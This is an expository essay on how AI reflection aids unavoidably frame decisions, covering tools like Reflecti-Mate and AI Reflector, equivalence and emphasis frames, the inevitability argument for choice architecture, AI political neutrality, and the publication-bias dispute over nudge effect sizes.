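# Unavoidable framing in AI reflection aids, and whether it justifies steering

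## What is a reflection aid, and what is a frame?

A reflection aid is a tool that helps a person think through a decision or a value without making the decision for them. It can be a printed list of questions, but increasingly it is a conversational AI system that asks about the decision, follows up on the answers and may sum up what the person has said. People have used such systems to think about careers, having children and public policy.

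Every reflection aid has to put the decision into words, and there is always more than one way to do that. A frame, or framing, is one of the possible ways of wording, ordering or emphasising a decision. Frames can change what people choose. Some defenders of choice architecture (roughly, the deliberate arrangement of the settings in which people choose) therefore make the inevitability argument, which is that since every presentation influences choice, designers may as well pick the one with the best influence. How well this argument fits AI reflection aids depends first on what these tools do and which kinds of frame they use.

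### What AI reflection aids do

The philosopher John Dewey defined reflection as the "active, persistent and careful consideration" of a belief in light of the grounds for it, and designers still cite his definition. In *Reflective Computing*, Akhtar (2026) scored 134 interactive systems from the past thirty years and found that only 20 met a strict definition of supporting reflection. Akhtar picked well-known systems by hand, so this proportion is weak evidence about software in general.

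*Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system that does aim at reflection. The study's 128 participants were in the middle of a big life decision, such as quitting a job, buying a home or caring for a family member. Each participant first wrote down their thoughts alone. Half then talked to Reflecti-Mate and half to a simpler agent. In Reflecti-Mate, a language model sorts the person's thoughts into internal (feelings and values), external (constraints, facts, other people) and experiential (what has happened to them or to people they know). The program scores each category by adding the number of distinct thoughts in it to the number of elaborations on them. If someone has written at length about money and past jobs but hardly at all about feelings, the next new topic is feelings. At other turns, the agent asks for more detail on a thought the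 person has said little about. It gives no advice, and ten participants across the two groups complained about that or wrote that they had expected some.

Google DeepMind's AI Reflector does a similar job for political opinions. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 participants. The chatbot, which was instructed to be strictly neutral, spent seven minutes helping some of them state their view on a contested US policy, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. All participants then discussed the policy in groups of three. During the reflection stage, 30.1% of the chatbot's users changed their answer on a seven-point agreement scale, compared with 23.0% of people who wrote replies to similar questions without AI and 17.4% of people who watched an unrelated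 video. By the end of the group discussion, the average total change was about the same in all three conditions, and opinions had moved in the same direction. The neutral chatbot therefore seems to have led people to change their minds sooner, not more, but a person who decides alone straight after the chat has no group discussion to reduce the difference.

PROBE, which often comes up alongside these systems, is a coding scheme rather than a chatbot. In *Reflection Before Action* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025), human coders used it to label each thought in 40 written reflections on life decisions with one of seven aspects: belief, awareness of difficulties, feeling, intention, experience, alternative perspective and insight. They also marked whether the writer had elaborated the thought. The average reflection covered 3.2 of the seven aspects, and none covered all seven,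 yet the writers rated their own breadth and depth at nearly 4 out of 5. That gap is the reason for a tool that would show people their own patterns of thought before they decide. The 2025 paper proposed such a tool but did not build it. *Why This and Not That?* (Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel, 2026) later gave Reflecti-Mate a similar feature, in which the agent pauses, describes the pattern it has detected and asks the user what to make of it.

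Some reflection aids work by giving feedback rather than asking questions. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) mentions ExtendAI, which places its feedback inside the reasons the user has already written.

### Where the tool has to choose

Suppose a woman has a secure job with a good salary and a pension. Her father can no longer manage alone, and she asks an AI to help her think about leaving the job to care for him. The AI might open like this:

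> Leaving would give you time with your father while he can still enjoy your company, and you would see for yourself how he is doing. What would you most want from that time?

Or it might open like this:

> Leaving would mean giving up your salary and the pension you are building, and a job this secure may be hard to find again. What would you find hardest to lose?

Neither opening contains anything false or any advice, and both end with an open question. But she will start by describing afternoons with her father if she answers the first, and with money if she answers the second.

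Besides choosing the first question, a reflection aid must decide how to word gains and losses, what order to put the considerations in, how to summarise, and what to suggest doing next.

The same fact can be worded as a gain or a loss. If the woman's savings would cover 60% of her present spending, they would leave 40% uncovered, and the AI will usually mention one figure and let her work out the other.

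The choice and order of considerations seem to affect at least how people talk. The Reflecti-Mate study compared Reflecti-Mate with a simpler agent that ran on the same language model and had the same goal, to broaden and deepen the person's thinking. The simpler agent made up every question from one fixed instruction and the conversation so far. Reflecti-Mate also kept a running record of what the person had covered, used it to decide whether to open a new topic or deepen an old one, and opened new topics with questions the researchers had written in advance. The study cannot separate the effects of these differences. Tarvirdians and colleagues counted words associated with analytic, emotional and intuitive thinking in what participants wrote. With the simpler agent, analytic language dominated, whatever style the person had started with. Reflecti-Mate's users wrote less analytically (Cohen's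 d = −0.51, about half a standard deviation lower) and somewhat more emotionally (d = 0.35) and intuitively (d = 0.24). Word counts are a rough measure and can't show what anyone was thinking. Still, people wrote differently with the two agents, though the researchers built both to ask short questions and offer no opinions.

Evidence on the summary and the next step comes from a career-reflection program that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) used language models to label all 17,930 turns of the program's conversations, after testing the models against two human coders on a small sample. In one version of the program the agent wrote the closing summary, and in the other the participant did. Even when the participant wrote the summary, 84% of the agent's turns restated or interpreted what the person had said. In the example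 of the woman with the ailing father, the agent chooses which half of her answer to repeat each time it does this.

The same agent pressed people toward a next step, because its designers had built each session around settling on a goal, an obstacle or a plan. In 45% of the turns that asked the participant to choose, the agent also offered praise, often for one of the options. When people declined to choose, it almost always asked again. Participants who received more of these requests reported more doubt about their career plans at the end. Nepal and colleagues are rightly cautious about this result, because a hesitant person draws more requests and may end up more doubtful anyway.

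### Equivalence frames and emphasis frames

Druckman (2001) notes that researchers use "frame" to mean either the words, images and phrases of a message or something in the mind of the person choosing. The message matters most to a designer, because it is the part a designer controls.

There are two kinds of frames. Equivalence frames state the same facts in different words, such as "90% survival" and "10% mortality". Emphasis frames highlight different true considerations, so they present different information. The 60% and 40% figures for the woman's savings are equivalence frames. The two openings are emphasis frames, because a reader couldn't infer the pension from a sentence about time with her father.

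The best-known test of equivalence frames is the "Asian disease" problem from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981). They asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between two programs, one with a certain result and one that was a gamble. One group read the results in terms of lives saved, and another in terms of lives lost.

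| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose certain option | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Lives lost (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 do | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so the two certain options describe the same outcome. The two gambles are also identical, and on average each saves 200 people (a third of 600), as many as the certain options. Yet most students chose the certain option under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

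Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by a reference point, the state of affairs from which a person counts gains and losses. "Saved" invites people to start from 600 deaths and count gains, while "die" invites them to start from no deaths and count losses. Each further life saved adds a little less value than the one before, so saving 200 people is worth more than a third as much as saving 600, and the certain option looks better. Each further death likewise adds a little less to the loss, so 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-thirds chance of 600, and the gamble looks better. (Their full account, prospect theory, also adjusts the probabilities.) Reference points also appear in reflection tools that don't use AI. Zhu, Mah and Cho (2026), in *Toward Pluralizing Reflection in HCI through Daoism*, cite earlier work in which standards such as "10,000 steps a day" skewed how people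 read their own exercise data.

No student saw both versions of the problem, so the experiment did not directly observe anyone changing their choice. But if the two groups were alike, at most 22 in every 100 people would have taken the certain option under both wordings. Since 72 took it under the first, at least 50 in 100 are frame-dependent choosers, people whose choice changes when only the frame changes. That is a large share, but it comes from one hypothetical problem in a classroom, so it doesn't establish how large framing effects usually are.

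Emphasis frames have their own research tradition, mainly in political communication. A speaker on homelessness, for example, may emphasize its effects on children or its cost to the emergency services. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) reports an earlier review of framing experiments in political communication, in which about nine in ten frames were emphasis frames. Psychologists tested equivalence frames more often than researchers in other disciplines did, and they produced the classic demonstrations of equivalence framing.

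A conversation with a reflection aid, by contrast, consists mostly of emphasis frames. Reflecti-Mate, for example, has one stock question about what the person's heart wants and another about what external constraints stand in the way. These are different questions, rather than two wordings of the same one, so the Asian disease figures are a poor guide to how such a conversation affects someone. The political experiments are only a somewhat better guide, since they deal with public issues rather than a person's own job or parent.

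A change of choice also means different things under the two kinds of frame. A student who would switch programs because "saved" became "die" has learned nothing new about the programs, and would probably be embarrassed to see the two answers side by side. The woman who leans toward leaving after the first opening may have been pushed, or she may have remembered a good reason that the salary had crowded out, and an observer could not tell which. The distinction between the two kinds of frame is not perfectly sharp, because equivalent wordings can also carry hints. Brugman points out that a speaker who mentions the two-thirds of voters in favour, and not the third against, lets the audience guess which side the speaker is on.

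### Defaults, nudges and steering

A default is the option a person gets if they do nothing. For the woman in the example, the default is staying in her job, because she would have to write a letter to resign.

Conversations have defaults too. Reflecti-Mate originally moved on to the least-covered category of thought without asking the user. A later version paused at these points instead, which happened 232 times across 62 people. Each time, the agent described the pattern, asked the person to explain it and let them pick the next topic, without revealing which one it would have chosen. People picked the agent's default in 45.3% of cases, so a silent default would have differed from what the person wanted more than half the time. Because the default was hidden, the figure does not measure how strongly defaults influence people. Tarvirdians and colleagues also found that the same pattern could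 have very different reasons. Some people had neglected a topic on purpose, and others did not know why they had.

The remaining terms depend on what the designer knows and wants. A choice environment is the setting in which someone chooses, whether or not anyone designed it with behaviour in mind. Suppose a company's chatbot starts with the disadvantages whenever a user mentions resigning, and nobody at the company has noticed. The woman using it is still in a choice environment, and it may well make her more likely to stay in her job.

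Choice architecture is a choice environment that someone arranged knowing how it would affect behaviour. The chatbot's opening becomes choice architecture if a designer writes it knowing from tests that the cost opening led more users to stay.

A nudge is choice architecture that leaves all options open and easy to take, and its designer usually means it to benefit the chooser. For example, the chatbot might suggest that the woman wait a week before resigning, a suggestion she can easily ignore. If it refused to discuss resigning, or withheld the option of unpaid leave when she asked for alternatives, that would not be a nudge, because it would close off an option or make it hard to find.

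Steering means choosing a presentation because it moves people toward an outcome the designer prefers, so it depends on the designer's reason. Suppose two designers have read the same test results and both adopt the cost opening. One adopts it because she believes most people regret giving up a pension, and she is steering. The other adopts it because users found it easier to understand. He knows its effect, so his opening is choice architecture, but he is not steering because he did not choose it for that effect. The woman using the aid reads the same words either way and could not tell from them which designer chose them.

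A nudge isn't necessarily steering either. A designer may suggest the week's wait without having a view on whether she should leave her job, although waiting does keep her in it for that week.

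## Can any presentation be neutral?

The inevitability argument starts from the premise that no presentation leaves people's choices alone. Its best-known illustration is a cafeteria. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003), a legal scholar and an economist, imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of the foods they come to first. The food has to stand in some order, and they give her four strategies for choosing one:

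1. Pick the order that she thinks would make customers best off.
2. Pick at random.
3. Pick the order that she thinks would make customers as obese as possible.
4. Give customers what she thinks they would choose on their own.

Sunstein and Thaler expect nobody to defend a cafeteria director who arranges the food at random or in the order that makes customers fattest. Opponents of paternalism would tell her to give customers what they would choose on their own, but Sunstein and Thaler reply that she often can't. If customers take whichever comes first, fruit or cake, they may have no independent choice for her to copy, because the food is always in some order.

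This reply is a little too quick, because a customer may have a settled wish to eat less cake and still take it when it is in front of him. The order of the food only makes that preference easier or harder to act on. Sunstein and Thaler rely on such preferences themselves when they write that people make decisions they would change if they had more willpower. They also limit their claim to a range of cases, conceding that no way of framing a savings plan would lead people to save 99% of their income. Still, the director has to pick some order, and she can't find a neutral one by asking what people would take without any order.

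The same holds for governments. Contract law must presume either that employers can fire workers at will or that they need cause, and the presumption can affect what the two sides agree to even when they are free to change it. The state therefore can't stay out of the matter, which is why Sunstein and Thaler call the anti-paternalist position "a literal nonstarter". Requiring people to choose, instead of setting a default, also affects the outcome. In a study Sunstein and Thaler cite, more workers joined a retirement plan when they had to answer yes or no than when they had to sign up on their own, but fewer than when their employer enrolled them automatically.

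### Four claims about what is inevitable

Sunstein and Thaler call a policy paternalistic if it attempts to influence people's choices in a way that will make them better off. By this definition, a cafeteria director can easily avoid paternalism by arranging the food at random or putting the most profitable dishes first, since neither is an attempt to make people better off. But when Sunstein and Thaler write that there is no alternative to a kind of paternalism, they add "at least in the form of an intervention that affects what people choose". This broader sense would also include arranging the food to make people gain weight.

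In *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, Ivanković and Moles (2025) complain that defenders of nudging have called nudging, paternalism and choice architecture inevitable almost interchangeably. They separate these three claims from one another and from the claim that the choice environment always influences people. One exception refutes a claim of inevitability, and a chatbot for people thinking of leaving their jobs can provide examples of most of the exceptions.

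| Claim | A chatbot that would be an exception |
|---|---|
| Influence from the choice environment is inevitable | None, because whatever the chatbot writes becomes part of the setting in which the user decides |
| Choice architecture is inevitable | One whose makers have no idea how its opening affects users |
| Nudging is inevitable | One that makes the option of unpaid leave very hard to find |
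| Paternalism is inevitable | One that promotes whichever choice earns its maker the most money |

Ivanković and Moles accept that influence is unavoidable but say it is only "trivially so", because opponents of nudging never denied it. Those opponents object to one person arranging another's surroundings with the effect in mind. The fact that influence is unavoidable doesn't settle whether that is permissible.

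The claim about nudging fails even if nudges don't have to benefit the chooser, because designers can also make an option inconvenient to choose. Ivanković and Moles give the example of a cafeteria that moves its desserts to a different place, so getting one is a nuisance.

Choice architecture is the difficult case, partly because writers define it differently. Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, insists that it is unavoidable, and his examples include shop layouts, television channel numbers and legal rules that grew out of custom. If customs that nobody designed count as choice architecture, he is right, but his claim is then the same as the claim that influence is unavoidable.

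On the narrower definition, a designer who doesn't know the effect of a setting is not a choice architect. Ivanković and Moles grant that an organisation could keep behavioural experts away from design decisions or arrange things at random, though they think both are often impractical or undesirable. Designers also find it harder to remain ignorant as behavioural research spreads. Ignorance would be a weak excuse for an AI company, which could compare two openings across thousands of conversations.

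### Can people escape the influence?

The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell (2005), whom Ivanković and Moles quote, disputed even the claim that influence is inevitable. He objected that it is inevitable only while people "remain subject to these irrational influences". He cited two experimental papers from the 1990s to argue that asking people for their reasons can reduce the effect of gain and loss framing.

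This objection matters more for a reflection aid than for a cafeteria, since asking for reasons is much of what a reflection aid does. It is probably strongest against equivalence frames. If the woman with the ailing father has to explain why savings that cover 60% of her spending are enough, she can work out from that figure that 40% is uncovered. But if the AI has mentioned only afternoons with her father, she can give excellent reasons for wanting them without the pension coming up. The AI also has to word its request for reasons somehow, and "What makes you want to leave?" will bring out different reasons from "What is keeping you there?"

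The philosopher Scott Gelfand thinks doctors should warn people about the influence of nudges. In *The Meta‐Nudge* (2016), he argued that many nudges in medical consent that others had called unavoidable can be avoided. In *Nudging, Bullshitting, and the Meta-Nudge* (2023), he concedes that some can't. A surgeon has to wear something, and if patients are more likely to agree to surgery when she wears scrubs than when she wears a white coat, either choice influences them. She also has to describe the odds, as an 85% success rate, a 15% failure rate or both.

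The doctor can tell the patient that scrubs, or talk of success rates, tend to make people favour surgery. Gelfand calls this a meta-nudge because the warning is itself a nudge. It is meant to return the patient to her state of mind before the first nudge. Gelfand knew of no study that had tested such warnings on nudges, and relied on an experiment by Hans-Peter Erb and colleagues on priming, in which cues that people encounter beforehand change their attitude to risk. Drawing attention to the priming cancelled its effect and could even overcorrect it.

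Overcorrection would be a problem in the clinic, since a patient who turns against surgery because of a warning about scrubs has no better reason than one who chose it because of the scrubs. The warning is also meant to return a patient to her earlier view, which is hard if she first heard of the operation from the surgeon, because she may not have had one.

Ivanković and Moles don't dispute that reflection can help, but they argue that nobody can keep it up everywhere. They imagine a school cafeteria with posters about how the layout affects choices, and staff who ask students to think about their reasons. Jeff, a high school senior, stops at the posters and listens to the staff for several days. Then exams and his social life take over, the prompts lose their novelty, and the layout again affects what he chooses for lunch. Even a conscientious Jeff would run out of attention if he were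 asked to reflect in every setting where he made choices.

The woman in the example is better placed than Jeff, because she opened the chat to think about this decision. But a conversation may run to dozens of turns, and in each one the AI chooses what to ask and what to repeat. She can't examine all those choices while also thinking about her father, so limited attention is still a problem within the conversation, even when she is fully focused on the decision.

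### What "neutral" could mean

People who demand a neutral presentation and people who call it impossible often mean different things by "neutral". The word can mean that a presentation has no effect, that nobody intended its effect, that it favours no option on average, or that all sides accept it.

Every presentation has some effect, as the cafeteria example shows. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), the political philosopher John Rawls similarly thought it "undoubtedly impossible" for the state to be neutral in its effects, because educational institutions inevitably influence the social climate.

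Having no influence would also be a bad aim. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, describes how a developer might attempt it by letting a model talk to voters, measuring how far their voting intentions shift, and adjusting the model until the average shift is about zero. Since good arguments and new facts change people's minds, this training would reward the model for hiding them, arguing against them or lying. A career chatbot built this way would tend to hold the woman to whatever she was inclined to do when she opened it, even if she had never heard of unpaid leave. It would therefore have a large effect on anyone who would otherwise have changed her mind.

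A presentation can easily be neutral in intention. The designer who chose the cost opening for its clarity didn't mean to steer anyone, and neither did the company that never noticed its chatbot's habit. But this does little for the user, since the opening affects her just the same.

Favouring no option on average is harder, because someone has to define what counts as favouring none. If half of a chatbot's users resign after talking to it, the chatbot may still have favoured one option, because a tenth or nine tenths of them might have resigned without it. A developer could compare them with people who thought the decision over alone, but relatives and employers have framed it for those people too. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) argue that bias is a deviation from a standard. In their view, a law or a benchmark can supply a standard for a system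 that makes decisions, but nothing supplies one for the general use of a language model. They would rather ask what standpoint a model's answers reflect.

Even if their argument is right, a designer can still choose a baseline, state it and test against it. Sunstein thinks choice architecture is inevitable, but he also holds that its designers can aspire to neutrality among religions, between men and women, and across political views. So this kind of neutrality is possible in principle, but only relative to a baseline someone has chosen.

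Researchers have tested whether all sides can accept a presentation. Stray proposed that an AI asked about a controversy should give the answer that wins the most approval from each side while keeping the two sides' approval equal. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, using 20 divisive US issues and 7,434 participants. Each participant stated a position on four of the issues, read one AI answer on each and rated it. With ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, answers written from one side's perspective averaged about 0.75 with that side and below 0.5 with the other. Answers that gave each side a short paragraph averaged 0.68 with the more conservative side and 0.69 with the more liberal one.

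Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, so writing an answer acceptable to all sides is hard but possible. That score shows only modest approval, since 0.5 is the midpoint between approving and disapproving, and 0.75 means agreeing with the statement "I approve of this AI response". Some people also object to balance itself. After reading a balanced answer on school vouchers, one participant wrote that there were no two sides to consider.

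A Stanford Graduate School of Business article about research on perceived political slant notes that what users consider neutral may not be factually correct. A balanced answer also has to present one side first, so it may sway readers even if both sides call it fair.

For a private decision, the "sides" might be people who left work to care for a parent and people who kept their jobs. Neither opening in the woman's case is likely to satisfy both groups, but one that mentioned both the afternoons and the pension might.

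### The case that neutrality in AI is impossible

The position paper *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Several of its reasons for calling neutrality impossible concern the idea itself. Moderate views are also a political position, so adopting them doesn't make a system neutral. Taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality also rests on values of its own, such as tolerance and civility.

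They add that nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, because consequences are uncertain and no one can fully know a decision-maker's intentions. Their remaining reasons are technical. Models learn from text and ratings that reflect people's political leanings. A model's output also varies from one run to the next, so a model that was balanced on average could still slant a particular answer.

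These reasons are not equally strong. The point about moderate views also holds for personal decisions. Going part-time would be another option for the woman, with its own drawbacks, rather than a neutral midpoint. But the difficulty of confirming neutrality doesn't make it impossible, since a system could be neutral even if nobody could prove it. The technical reasons concern how developers currently build models, and Fisher and colleagues describe completely removing bias as an unsolved research challenge. They also allow that a narrower neutrality may be possible for people who accept values such as tolerance. It would require only that nobody justify political principles by claiming that one conception of the good life is superior.

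Their practical conclusion is milder than their title. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight ways to approximate it. A system can refuse a question, answer a related one, present every reasonable view, or label its answer as slanted. It can treat all users alike, mirror each user's outlook, or come with a public account of its leanings. The eighth way is to offer people a choice of many systems with different leanings.

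Each approach has a cost. Presenting every view, for example, can overload the reader and give weak views undeserved credit. But it is at least feasible. When Fisher and colleagues tested models, GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers to political opinion questions. However, GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and a human check of a small sample found only 75% agreement.

### Silence and the user's own words

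Refusing to answer can still favour one option, although refusing and mirroring may look like the safest of these approximations because the tool adds so little of its own. Suppose the woman asks the AI about leaving her job and it replies that it doesn't discuss personal decisions. The refusal favours her default, which is to stay in the job, much as Fisher and colleagues say that inaction favours the stronger side. She also misses anything useful the AI could have told her, such as the possibility of unpaid leave.

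The refusal need not push her toward the job, though. If her father phones that evening, he may become the strongest influence on her. Silence isn't neutral in effect, because it leaves the decision to whatever else is influencing her, though it can be neutral in intention, at least if the designer didn't choose it for its effect.

A partial answer can also mislead. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, someone asks an AI how much of a budget should go to schools, and it replies with the current share, 30%. The reader may take the figure as an endorsement. Similarly, if the AI told the woman only how much notice she would have to give, she might conclude that it expected her to resign.

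Repeating her own words seems more promising. Therapists do this to stay neutral, and Fisher and colleagues named "reflective neutrality" after the practice, although they use the term for a system that takes on the user's whole outlook. They warn that such a system may reinforce users' existing biases. Suppose she writes, "I feel selfish for wanting to keep my job." An AI that answers, "You feel selfish for wanting to keep your job," adds no idea of its own, but it repeats the word "selfish" without questioning it. If she picked up that word from her brother, the AI is also repeating his framing.

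*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) draws standards for political neutrality from interviews with senior experts. The experts judged each answer together with its question, and held that an answer should correct a loaded premise without overcorrecting. An AI that merely repeated the word "selfish" could fail that standard. But to correct the word, the AI would need a view of what a daughter owes her father, and the experts also wanted answers to be balanced and to avoid steering on questions of value.

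Repetition also becomes selective when she writes at length. If she sends 400 words about her father, her pension and her marriage, repeating all 400 would not help her, so the AI has to choose which parts to repeat.

The remaining option is an open-ended question such as "What is on your mind?", which mentions no considerations and so leaves her to choose them. But Tarvirdians and colleagues found that people who reflect alone leave out a good deal. An AI that only asks questions this open adds almost no emphasis of its own, but it also won't remind her of the pension if she has forgotten it.

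## How large are framing and default effects?

Even if every presentation has some influence, that influence could be too small to matter, and its size varies widely. In problems like the Asian disease problem, the wording shifts the choices of roughly 25 people in 100, and defaults are about as strong on average. The average nudge is much weaker and probably shifts one or two people in 100. Researchers have argued for years over this last figure because published studies suggested a far larger one.

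### From effect sizes to people

Most of these studies report Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation. To turn d into people, imagine that everyone's leaning toward an option is a number, that these numbers form a bell curve, and that people above some cut-off choose the option. If half of people choose it to begin with, the cut-off is in the middle of the curve. A nudge with d = 0.43 slides the whole curve up by 0.43 standard deviations, which puts 67% of people above the cut-off. In symbols,

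new share = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old share) + d),

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| d | Example | New share, starting from 50% | New share, starting from 10% | Extra people per million, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Average nudge after one correction for publication bias | 51.6% | 10.7% | 16,000 |
| 0.20 | A "small" effect by convention | 57.9% | 14.0% | 79,000 |
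| 0.43 | Average nudge before correction | 66.6% | 19.7% | 166,000 |
| 0.60 | Asian disease problem in a large replication | 72.6% | 24.8% | 226,000 |
| 0.68 | Average default | 75.2% | 27.4% | 252,000 |

An effect of 0.04 is too small for any one person to notice, but among a million people facing an evenly balanced decision, it would change the outcome for 16,000. These are net figures, so more people may change their choice if some switch in each direction.

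### How publication bias inflates an average

A meta-analysis pools the results of earlier studies, mostly published ones. If researchers publish mainly the studies that found an effect, the pooled average will be too high.

Figures from *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) show how this happens. The paper compares nudge trials in academic journals with trials by government "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural research to public services. The typical academic treatment group had 484 people, enough to reliably detect only effects of 6.3 percentage points or more. In a trial of that size, an estimate has to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. If the true effect were 1 point, only trials whose samples happened to exaggerate it would reach that threshold, and someone who read only those trials would think the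 effect was at least four times as large as it was.

Selection models estimate how many results are missing. The analyst assumes a shape for the spread of true effects, usually a bell curve, and lets the chance of publication jump when a result becomes significant. The analyst then finds the average, spread and publication chances that best fit the published results. Using such a model, DellaVigna and Linos estimated that academics wrote up and published only about a tenth of the trials without a significant result. The correction in effect counted each published trial of this kind about ten times, which lowered the average effect in the academic trials from 8.7 points to 3.2.

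Other methods compare small studies with large ones. Small studies need bigger estimates to reach significance, so publication bias exaggerates their effects more. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, found this pattern in field studies of attempts to change people's environmental behaviour without paying them. Studies with fewer than 100 people per group had an average d of 0.34 in the intended direction, while those with more than 500 had an average of 0.03. Two methods, PET and PEESE, fit a line or curve through such results and extend it to a hypothetical study with no sampling error. They can overcorrect, because the effects in small studies are sometimes really larger. For example, a researcher who speaks to each participant in person can't easily recruit thousands, but may well be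 more persuasive than a letter.

Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) avoids relying on any one of these methods by fitting many models, some with an average effect and some without, and with different kinds of publication bias or none. It averages their estimates, giving more weight to the models that predicted the data better. It produces a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit "no average effect" and "some average effect". A Bayes factor of 1 favours neither, and a factor above 10 is strong evidence for one over the other.

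Finally, z-curve uses how far the significant results lie above the significance threshold. The closer they are to it, the weaker the studies probably were and the more nonsignificant results must be missing. Z-curve estimates what share of all the studies, published or not, should have been significant, and the analyst compares that with the share of published studies that were.

### The dispute over nudges

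In early 2022, Mertens and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 447 effects from 212 publications on nudging and found an average effect of d = 0.43. They calculated that the average would fall to 0.31 if publication bias was moderate and to 0.08 if it was severe, but they presented the uncorrected figure as their main result. The journal printed three critical letters that July.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, applied RoBMA to the same data. The average effect fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. The Bayes factor was 0.95, so the data favoured neither an effect nor its absence, which makes the letter's title easy to misread. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.11 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one.

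Maier and colleagues also corrected the estimates for each type of nudge separately. The average effect of nudges that change the information people see, including its wording, fell from 0.25 to zero, with strong evidence against an average effect. The effect of reminders and similar help fell from 0.22 to 0.01. The effect of nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults, fell from 0.58 to 0.12, but with a range from 0 to 0.43 and inconclusive evidence. The information result is the most relevant because a reflection aid works mostly through wording and information. But it is an average, and effects varied within all three types.

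In another of the letters, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues tried three other corrections and got estimates of −0.01, 0.06 and 0.08, but they put more stress on how much the effects varied. Assuming severe publication bias, the original analysis implied that 95% of effects lay within 1.14 of an average close to zero, so a nudge could have a huge effect in either direction. Some of that variation may itself come from publication bias. Szaszi and colleagues concluded that researchers had barely identified the conditions under which nudges work, though they named defaults as an exception to their pessimism. In the remaining letter, *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, Bakdash and Marusich (2022) pointed out that the published effects stop abruptly around zero and have a long tail of large values,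 so 63% of them were below the supposed average.

In November, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), the psychologists behind the blog Data Colada, objected to the meta-analysis as a whole in *Meaningless Means #1*. They looked up the studies with the largest and smallest effects among reminders and among food nudges. The largest reminder effect, d = 1.18, came from text messages telling teenagers to go to bed. The messages had no significant effect on the full sample of 46, but they did on the 20 white participants, the only subgroup the meta-analysis included. The largest food effect, d = 3.08, came from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta and people ate more. The researcher who ran that study told Simmons and his colleagues that it had nothing to do with nudging.

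Simmons and colleagues argued that averaging such studies is like averaging the heights of a two-storey building and a two-metre wall and getting "two", which is useless because the units differ. They thought the corrected average was no better. If defaults have large effects, a true average of zero would require other nudges to backfire just as strongly, which they found implausible. They also suspected publication bias in the opposite direction, since researchers may not study nudges whose effects are already obvious.

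Maier and colleagues answered in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that an average still helps readers judge a single surprising result. A restaurant with two five-star ratings is probably not better than one with 200 ratings averaging 4.7, and a reader should be just as wary of an effect of d = 1.18 found in 20 teenagers. Combining that result with the corrected average and spread for its type of nudge lowers the estimate to 0.07. They conceded that their title should have said "no overall evidence", but calculated that only 21.5% of the nudges in the data had a true effect above 0.3.

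The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack returned to the dispute in September 2026, in Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*. He refitted the critics' models and reported the spread of true effects, which the letters had left out or played down. The standard deviation was about 0.3 in RoBMA and 0.5 in the selection model, so both models imply that many nudges have real effects. He also traced the near-zero average to the assumption, in both models, that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. The published effects look like the right half of such a curve, so the models' estimates include a left half of unpublished nudges that backfired. But the published effects would look much the same if few nudges backfire, most do almost nothing and a few work well. The true average would then be above zero. The data alone can't show which account is right.

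This is a good objection, and DellaVigna and Linos had also found the bell-curve assumption too restrictive for their academic trials. Schimmack's next step is less convincing. He averaged only the positive part of each fitted curve and got 0.26 from RoBMA and 0.44 from the selection model, the latter close to the original 0.43. The positive part of any distribution spread around zero has a positive average, so these figures would help a designer only if she could tell beforehand which nudges have positive effects.

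His z-curve analysis doesn't rely on the bell curve. Among the positive results, 66% were significant, but z-curve estimated that only 46% should have been. That implies about 43 missing results for every 100 positive results in the journals. However, the plausible range for the 46% runs from 17% to 73%, so the number missing could be anywhere from none to nearly 300. The corrected average for positive results was 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60. Replication Index is therefore right that the letters didn't show nudges to be useless, but the z-curve results don't rule out severe publication bias.

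### Trials that nobody could leave out

A set of trials with no missing results provides better evidence. DellaVigna and Linos studied two American nudge units that kept records of every trial they ran, whether or not it worked. The sample of 126 trials covered 23 million people, and a typical treatment group had about 10,000. Most of the nudges were letters or emails that used simpler wording, reminders or comparisons with other people.

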